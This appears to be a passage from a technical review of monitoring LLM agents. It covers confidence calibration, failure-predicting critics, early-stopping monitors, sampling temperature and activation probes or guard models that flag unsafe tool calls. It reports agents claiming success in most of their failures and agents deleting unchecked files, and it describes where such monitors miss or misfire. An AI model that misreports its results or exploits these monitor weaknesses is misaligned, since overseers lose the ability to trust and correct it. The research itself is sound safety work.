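If two steps of a task succeed with probabilities $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 when the steps are independent and 0.855 when the correlation $\rho$ between their successes is 0.5. Calibrating the confidence in each step makes the estimates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ right on average but leaves $\rho$ unknown.

There is a correct way to multiply. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step succeeded. If the run succeeds only when all $T$ of its steps do, its chance of success is

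$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

In the coin example where both steps need heads, the first step succeeds half the time, and the second always succeeds once the first has, so the formula gives the right answer, 1/2. $\lambda_t$ is hard to estimate because a developer can learn it only from runs without an error so far, and the longer the task, the fewer of these there are.

For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated the chance of avoiding a wrong move, and the relative error was larger over longer runs. Over the first 20 steps, the estimate was 49% and the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

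A harness would normally have to multiply the confidences the agent reports, which adds another error when the agent is overconfident. Suppose 20 independent steps each have a 90% chance of success and the agent reports 95% for each. Multiplying its reports gives a 36% chance that every step succeeds, but the true chance is 12%. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions. In the one condition where its errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence contributed about ten times as much error as the correlation did. In practice, then, overconfidence may matter more than dependence between steps.

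### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, avoided multiplication by asking for the chance that a whole coding task would succeed. They used 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to several files in real software projects. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The second agent could read the project's files but not run the code.

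After reading the finished changes, the Gemini reviewer predicted success 77% of the time on average, while the Gemini coding agent succeeded on 22% of tasks. The GPT reviewer predicted 73%, compared with an actual success rate of 35%, and the Claude reviewer predicted 61%, compared with 27%.

The reviewers also ranked the attempts poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58 after the attempt. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher before any code existed, between 0.53 and 0.64. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking change makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty is large, and the interval for GPT's AUROC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

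Confidence tended to fall during the attempt. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through. It fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so a harness that stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

After an attempt, the reviewer estimated the chance of success more accurately when prompted to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps first, rather than asked whether the change was correct. The average gap between stated and actual success rates fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

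In one task, the coding agent had to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier. It added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches, but the change failed. The ordinary reviewer had called the change consistent with the existing code and given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that another function would still leave the identifier out of the result.

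That example shows the prompt at its best. For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad changes, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates did much better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered estimates more for bad changes than for good ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

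These AUROCs are far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found at the end of research tasks. The reviewers may have done badly because they could not run anything. On TerminalBench, where agents saw the output of their own commands, stated confidence at the last step had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. The models and tasks differed too, so this explanation is only a guess.

An agent's final message is also an unreliable guide to whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents on AppWorld, a simulation of personal apps whose databases show what an agent did. Among designs that explicitly signal completion, agents claimed success in 76% of their failures.

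### Acting on a prediction

Predicting a failure accurately does not settle how to respond to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to read an agent's steps and predict whether the run would fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, far higher than any of the early signals discussed so far. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at more than 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the prompt.

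Intervening greatly reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate, which fell from 64% to 38.5% on HotpotQA in the best variant, and from 47% to 17% on GAIA, a test for general assistants. GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-8B lost much less, but no variant did better than leaving the agent alone on either benchmark. Interventions helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed under a limit of 15 actions. Qwen3-8B's success rate there rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

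Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with a simple balance. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of failures ($r$) and ruined about 56% of successes ($d$), so the failure rate must exceed a threshold of about 82% for intervention to help. The formula predicts a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B's success rate. With the same $r$ and $d$, an agent that failed on half its tasks would lose 22 points. A developer can estimate the failure rate, $r$ and $d$ in a pilot of this size before switching the critic on.

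Most of the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions at the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. When an intervention undid a correct answer, the agent often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. The critic's accuracy seems to have mattered little. With Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic's interventions, and 49% with random interventions at the same frequency.

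Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. They calculated this by counting interventions only in runs that would have failed without them. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, but this requires actions that can safely be repeated. The estimate for the critic assumes that each intervention undoes an action and retries. A more specific correction might rescue more runs.

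A success rate also doesn't fully measure an intervention's value. Interrupting an agent just before it deletes a customer's records could be worthwhile even if the task then fails. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected outcomes of intervening and continuing, whatever the probability of failure.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

The critic's AUROC of 0.94 may overstate how well it detects that a particular run has gone wrong. Vasudev and colleagues tested it on steps from 21 tasks, and a critic can do well on such a test just by recognising hard tasks.

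*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repairs to Django, a widely used web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that ignores the run could give every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the 18 pairs from the same task, so its AUROC is 0.90, counting each tie as half. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all attempts get the same score.

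In general, the usual pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In the Django example it is 18%. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, it was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure barely measured whether a predictor could distinguish good runs from bad ones.

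Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined the same confusion with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. Seven models had each attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified once. Because there were no repeated runs, the within-task figures compare different models on the same repair, so a predictor can also score higher by recognising a weak model. The table shows the main results from both studies.

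| Study | Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, Llama 3 agents | Failure rate of the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| | First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| | First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Same study, Qwen3-Coder agent | First 2 to 20 turns of the run | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| Shi and Assunção, seven models | Failure rate of other models on the task | 0.924 | 0.500 |
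| | Which model is running | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| | Text of the run up to step 20 | 0.624–0.630 | 0.604–0.610 |

The predictors in the last row did modestly well mostly because they had learned to recognise the weaker models. When the overall stronger model failed a repair and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors ranked the pair correctly only 42% of the time. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the difficulty of the repair and the identity of the model, adding the text of the run improved prediction by an amount statistically equivalent to zero.

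Early signals of failure may exist but be too weak to detect reliably. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task prediction improved as runs went on, at least for the Llama agents. Across 17 models in another collection, prediction was easier for weak models than for strong ones, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, monitors of this kind may become less useful as models improve.

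Probing internal states did not solve the problem in these tests. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported that activation probes could predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, their own probes averaged only 0.51. The two groups used different tasks, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but the earlier probes may have detected hard tasks rather than signs that a particular run would fail.

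The right response to a failure depends on its cause. If the task is too hard, the agent should stop or ask for help, and if the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. The same model should try again only after a bad run. Bad runs are common. In a smaller set of repeated attempts by two Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs and 53% to the difficulty of the repair. Current alarms mainly flag hard repairs, where a retry is least likely to work.

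### Stopping runs to save money

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated how good a monitor would have to be for early stopping to increase the number of tasks solved. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors that decided at the fifth turn whether to stop. In their main test, early stopping helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller one. Real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were easy helped far more. With two million tokens, an agent solved about 167 tasks when it started with those that another model had usually solved and that the agent itself needed few tokens for, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

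Other groups nevertheless report savings. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports saving 15% to 20% of all tokens, with a threshold meant to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever the model judged the task infeasible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks could produce some of these savings by stopping work on them sooner. Shi and Assunção note that restarting from scratch after an alarm in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* raised the success rate by only 0.2 points.

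In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping on more recent agents. They trained small models on completed runs to predict failure from an agent's last three steps. The first check came at the fifth step, and the check was repeated every three steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, the monitor let 99% of the successful runs continue but stopped only 5% of the failing ones, and the cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On part of SWE-bench Pro, the cost fell by 24%, but the monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

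The monitor that catches more failures can be the one that saves less money. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the agent on SWE-bench Verified, the small monitor stopped none of the failing runs. Claude Opus 5, reading the same steps, stopped 32% of them with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. It also raised the cost per solved task by 35%, so Liang and colleagues count it as the worse choice. A company whose agent could delete data might accept that cost if Opus 5 caught the dangerous failures. However, the experiment recorded only whether the finished code passed its tests, so we can't tell how many of the runs with dangerous commands Opus 5 stopped, if any.

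## Lowering the sampling temperature

Lowering the temperature changes the model's choices directly. The early warnings tested on coding and research agents only describe how a run is going, so a harness or a person has to respond to them.

### Two possible actions

In the folder-tidying example, suppose the model is choosing between deleting the password backup and asking the user about it, and gives one of these actions a raw score of 2 and the other a score of 1. With two options, the softmax formula gives the higher-scoring action a probability of

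$$p = \frac{e^{2/T}}{e^{2/T}+e^{1/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/T}}$$

The table shows how often the agent takes this action at different temperatures and how often it makes the wrong choice in each of the two possible cases.

| Temperature | Takes the likelier action | Wrong choices if the likelier action is right | Wrong choices if the likelier action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 62% |
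| 1 | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the share of runs that delete the backup from 27% to 12% if asking has the higher score, but raises it from 73% to 88% if deleting does. At temperature 0, the agent always asks in the first case and always deletes the backup in the second.

An average error rate can hide this. Suppose the right action has the higher score in 90% of an agent's decisions, always by one point. At temperature 1 the agent gets about 32% of its decisions wrong, and at temperature 0 only 10%. For most tasks that is a large improvement. But the agent is now always wrong in the other 10% of situations, where it used to choose correctly about a quarter of the time. If those situations include the irreversible ones, the agent can do more damage even though it makes fewer mistakes.

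An error that repeats on every run is also harder to notice and correct. When the more likely action is wrong, five attempts at temperature 1 have a 79% chance of including at least one right choice, but five attempts at temperature 0 would all repeat the mistake. A monitor that looks for disagreement between reruns would then find none.

The example treats each action as a single choice, but a model writes a command token by token, so temperature 0 can produce an action that isn't the most likely one overall. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would archive a file in 40% of runs, delete the file in 30% and delete the whole folder in 30%. Archiving is the most likely action, but "delete" has a 60% chance of being the first word, so at temperature 0 the model always begins with "delete" and never archives the file.

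### 60,000 coding runs

Real agents vary from run to run even at temperature 0, although the discussion so far has assumed they don't. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the much larger Devstral-2. They tested each model in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, both at the temperature its developers suggest and at 0. They ran every combination ten times on each task, producing 60,000 trajectories.

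The share of repairs an agent completed varied between runs even when nothing was changed. Its best and worst runs through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The table gives the average and standard deviation (a measure of the spread between runs) for three of the combinations.

| Model and harness | Suggested temperature | Repairs completed at that temperature | Repairs completed at temperature 0 |
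|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |

The spread never shrank at temperature 0, and it grew in several combinations. Qwen3-32B in nano-agent had the largest relative increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and no single increase is large enough to rule out chance. The results suggest that temperature 0 didn't make agents' scores steadier, but they don't establish that it makes agents less predictable.

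A standard deviation of one point, or five of the 500 repairs, implies a lot of variation in individual tasks. If the repairs vary independently, each one adds at most 0.25 to the variance of the total, and it adds that much only when it is equally likely to succeed or fail. The total variance is 5², or 25, so roughly 100 repairs or more must have had an uncertain outcome at temperature 0.

Retries also show that an agent's attempts can differ at temperature 0. Of the twelve combinations, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 gained the most from having five attempts at each repair instead of one. The share of repairs it completed at least once was 24.9 percentage points higher than its single-attempt average, whereas the two would have been equal if it had repeated itself exactly.

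Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 also made one agent, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, complete about a third fewer repairs. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the loss to reduced exploration, which fits the case where the more likely action is wrong. The model could also work badly at temperatures far from the one its developers recommend, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference, but its suggested temperature of 0.2 is already close to 0.

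Lowering the temperature did delay the point at which two runs of the same task diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 9 to 32 with the same change in temperature. Because a trajectory can run to many thousands of tokens, even the runs at temperature 0 diverged almost at the start.

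In one repair, Qwen3-32B had to change Django's Paginator class so that programs could loop over its pages. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The model then planned to search for the Paginator class in the first run and to check the Django source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and completed the repair.

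### Why temperature 0 still varies

The cause is how computers add. They store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A model's raw scores come from enormous numbers of such additions, which the hardware performs in parallel. Bjarnason and colleagues name rounding, parallel processing, batching and hardware differences as sources of variation. Batching matters most for hosted models, because the service processes requests from many customers in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which the hardware does its additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests are in its group.

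At temperature 1, these differences would hardly matter. Two tokens with scores of 2.00001 and 2.00000 each have almost exactly a 50% chance, and changing the last digit barely affects those chances. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the higher score, so the same change can switch which token it picks. The model then continues from a different text, so a rounding error can lead to much larger differences in its later choices.

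Running the model on one's own machines doesn't by itself remove the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview locally and used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service, and all three varied. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 prompts to small models on a local server, five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 18%. Larsen used the software's default configuration, but a developer who controls the server can turn on stricter settings that make the calculations repeatable.

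Even a perfectly repeatable model gives the same output only for the same prompt, and an agent rarely gets the same prompt twice because its prompts include file listings, dates, search results and customers' messages. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters altered a model's performance. Passing a test at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act when the contents of a folder differ slightly.

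### Tool calls at the default temperature

Coding benchmarks record whether a repair works, so they provide little information about which actions vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026) examined the tool calls in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. One task was to find a contact's e-mail address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

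Yagubyan compared the sequences of tool names in each pair of runs by counting the insertions, removals and replacements needed to turn one into the other, then converted the count into a similarity between 0 and 1. Yagubyan also measured the overlap between the arguments at each step, much as Bouchard and Chauhan did for kinds of action.

Between runs, the order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, and the arguments 0.69. The models mostly followed the same procedure each time but filled in the details differently. Part of the gap arises because two runs that call different tools at the same step usually share no arguments there, so their argument similarity for that step is 0. When the request was vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. That difference was larger than the differences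 between models, so a clearer request may improve consistency more than a change of model.

Runs that used the same tools in the same order were also more likely to be right. Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where the sequences were most similar and 61% where they were least similar. Agreement between tool arguments didn't predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

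That conclusion seems too strong for agents that can do damage. In these tasks the arguments varied mostly in search terms, date formats and the wording of messages, where differences rarely matter. In a refund, the argument is the customer's number, and changing it sends the money to someone else. The scoring checked whether an agent had used the required tools, put acceptable values in the key arguments and answered the request, but not whether it had taken extra actions. An agent that did the job and also sent an unwanted e-mail could therefore pass.

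All the runs used a temperature of 1.0, which Yagubyan describes as the default for most providers. The study therefore shows how much agents vary in ordinary use. It doesn't test how much a lower temperature would reduce that variation, and Yagubyan lists the lack of a comparison at temperature 0 as a limitation.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Two studies varied the temperature and measured whether a chat model refuses a harmful request, which is closer to measuring safety. Larsen tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five replies to each prompt at each temperature. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as a flip if its five replies did not all get the same label.

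On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The increase varied a good deal between models. The rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 12.0% to 18.4% for Qwen3 8B.

Some of the flips at temperature 0 came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In at least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 7B, all five replies were identical but the judge labeled them differently. The true rate of changed decisions at temperature 0 is therefore somewhat lower than 7.8%, but Larsen's data aren't enough to determine by how much.

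Flip rates measure consistency, and a model that always complies is as consistent as one that always refuses. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the more random replies may have been less coherent and so less useful to someone with a harmful purpose, which would not make the model meaningfully safer. Either way, these results do not support the idea that a lower temperature makes a model refuse more often.

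Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured how often replies failed rather than how often they changed. Failures included unsafe replies and missed refusals. The main temperature comparison used one small model, Gemma-3N-E4B, with 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature. Reliability, defined as the share of replies without a failure, was 94.6% at temperature 0 and 92.4% at temperature 1.

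That is about 55 failures per 1,000 replies at temperature 0, compared with 76 at temperature 1. A reduction of more than a quarter is worth having if it has no drawbacks, but most of the failures remain. The direction of the effect also differs from that in Larsen's compliance figures, though the two studies used different models, prompts and definitions of failure.

In a second test, Broadwater drew three replies per prompt at temperature 0 from four models, including GPT-4o. In 82% of the model-prompt pairs, none of the three replies failed. The failures clustered on a small number of prompts, and on several of these all three replies failed. On those prompts the wrong action seems to be the more likely one, in which case lowering the temperature can't help.

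Both studies tested chat replies, so their results are weak evidence about how agents act. In these tests, the user asks for something harmful and the safe response is to refuse. An agent that deletes the only copy of some passwords may do so while carrying out a harmless request, which gives it nothing to refuse. Agents also make many decisions in one task, and any of them could cause harm. A model that reliably refuses to give bomb-making instructions may still delete a file without checking it first.

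To test this directly, researchers would give an agent the same risky task, such as the folder with the backup, many times at several temperatures and count how often it did something unauthorised. None of these four studies did this. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded only whether repairs passed their tests, Yagubyan used a single temperature, and Larsen and Broadwater gave their models no tools. Their results don't show whether a lower temperature reduces harmful tool calls, increases them or makes no difference.

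### Models without a temperature setting

Developers can't lower the temperature on some recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, and its successor, Opus 4.8, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Top-k limits the model's choice to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Like temperature, both can make the output less random.

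Later models have the same restriction. It applied to Claude Sonnet 5 from its release in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling settings among those that cause an error. Anthropic also tells developers moving to Claude Haiku 5.5 to delete all three settings from their requests. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit them for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Some older models still accept them, and a November 2026 note about text watermarks mentions requests that set a temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

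The restriction also exists outside Anthropic. Yagubyan left OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, out of the main results because it has no temperature setting.

Developers can still choose an effort level on Fable 5.2, but this controls how deeply the model thinks, not how randomly it picks words. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic recommends guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt instead of sampling settings. Developers can use a prompt to tell an agent what to avoid, such as deleting backups, which they cannot do with temperature. But the model may not follow the prompt, as in the Replit incident.

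OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores the three settings on Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting the request. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 there gets a normal reply with no error message, and so may believe that the agent is running at 0.

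## Reading a model's internal states to flag unsafe actions

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. It might detect harmful actions that lowering the temperature can't prevent because they are the model's most likely choices. Probes separated unsafe runs from safe ones well in several experiments from 2026, but often did much worse on unfamiliar data or when false alarms had to be rare.

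### Training and reading a probe

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. To train a probe, researchers collect tool calls or whole trajectories and label each one, for example 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. They then run these texts through the model, without changing it, and save the activations at a chosen layer and token.

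The simplest probe gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant, the score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the constant is −0.6. The total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and the score is about 0.73. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, which for an unsafe example is −log *p*, where *p* is the score. The penalty is 0.31 for a score of 0.73 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. Training therefore moves the weights towards values that give unsafe examples high scores and safe ones low scores. The researchers then use separate examples to choose the layer and the threshold for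 an alarm.

Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. The choice of token determines how early the score is available. A score from the last token of the prompt comes before the model writes its tool call. A score from the last token of the call comes after the model has chosen the tool and arguments, but before the harness runs them. A score from the end of a trajectory comes after every action has taken effect.

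### Wrong tool calls

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained probes to catch mistaken tool calls before they run. Their agents did arithmetic and calculations about personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping. A call counted as wrong if its tool or arguments differed from a reference call. The probe combined the model's activations at the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. If the probe's score was too high, the harness could block the call, ask the user or have the model try again.

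The table gives the main results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures. The last column shows the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Model | Wrong calls caught | False-alarm rate | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy with no alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 18% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 62% | 24% | 74% | 83% |

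For Qwen-7B, only 34% of the probe's alarms were correct, and accepting every call would have been more accurate. Comparing three reruns was more accurate than the probe for all three models, at between 93% and 95%, and raised almost no false alarms. It caught 79% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls but only about 45% of Qwen-7B's. The probe's advantage is that it needs no reruns. Its results may somewhat overstate its performance, because for two of the models they cover all 2,411 calls in the dataset, although Healy and colleagues planned to keep only 20% for testing.

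Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, followed this up by testing 18 models on 750 requests each, using a simpler probe that read one token at the end of the call. They left out the models that got a fifth or more of their calls wrong. For most of the rest, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. They also beat a score based on token probabilities, which had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. The probes worked best on the middle and later layers. This is inconvenient for developers because the serving software used in the study exposed only the last layer, so the researchers had to pass each finished call through the model again with slower software.

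The probes also detected types of error missing from their training data. For example, many probes trained on wrong values, missing arguments and malformed calls had an AUROC above 0.75 on invented tools, unnecessary calls and arguments of the wrong type. Probes for wrong values, the type of error that would send a refund to the wrong customer, had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.98 on the dataset that supplied their training examples. When tested on a different dataset, the best results were only 0.70 to 0.75.

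Even the better probes would often interrupt an agent. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% of those by the smaller ones.

### The same action with a different tool description

A call that matches the reference can still be unsafe, so detecting harm requires different training examples. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared probes with guard models, which are separate language models trained to label content safe or unsafe. Most guard models were trained to moderate messages, so they can recognise a request for a weapon, but whether an agent's action is dangerous may depend entirely on the tool it uses or what the user authorised.

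To isolate this type of danger, Jiao and Anderson took 180 pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe, a benchmark of unsafe tool use. In one pair, a user provides Twitter login details, and the agent passes them to a login tool. In the safe version, the tool's description lists and explains two parameters, `username` and `password`. In the unsafe version, it lists only `u` and `p` with no explanation, so it doesn't show which parameter is for the password. All eight messages and the final action are identical in both versions.

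Jiao and Anderson checked how often each model scored the unsafe trajectory in a pair higher than the safe one. Three guard models, Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard3 and AgentDoG, did no better than chance when scored on their own output. Jiao and Anderson also scored trajectories using the models' activations. They averaged the difference between unsafe and safe activations over some of the pairs, then measured how far the remaining trajectories lay in that direction. This method ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly with activations from the guards, and up to 98% with activations from general-purpose models.

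The signal responded mainly to the tool the agent was using, rather than to a poor description of any available tool. When the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called, the method ranked the edited version above the original only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This shows that the models contain the information, but the comparison favours the activations because the researchers used labelled pairs to find the right direction, while the guards got no training on these pairs. The definition of "unsafe" is also narrow. The agent does exactly the same thing in both versions, and nobody reran the trajectories to see whether the poor description led to any harm.

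The activations that indicated unsafe tool use were largely unrelated to those that indicated harmful content, such as instructions for arming a drone. A direction learned from one was worse at detecting the other, so developers can't expect a probe trained on harmful messages to catch an unauthorised payment.

### TACIT on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson built a detector called TACIT on these findings. It passes the transcript of an agent's run, including the tool descriptions, through an ordinary language model and applies a probe to that model's activations. The model can be different from the one that runs the agent, so TACIT can monitor agents whose internal states are inaccessible. One of its test sets contained runs by GPT-4o and o3-mini. When the small model Qwen3-4B processes the transcript, the basic probe uses layer 22 of 36 and has 5,121 trainable parameters.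 A more elaborate version combines selected activations from many layers.

They trained and tested TACIT on six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories in total. They measured its performance with macro-F1, which starts from precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe runs caught). The F1 score combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

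Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe runs, here multiplied by 100. It penalises a detector that gives almost everything the same label. Qwen3Guard flagged fewer than 1% of the unsafe runs in TraceSafe, so its F1 was close to 0 for unsafe runs and about 0.69 for safe ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 34.7.

The table shows averages over the six benchmarks. For the last column, TACIT was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, with each benchmark left out in turn. AgentDoG, the best of the existing guards, was tested as released, with no further training.

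| Detector | Trained on part of every benchmark | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT basic probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT multi-layer, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT basic probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT multi-layer, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

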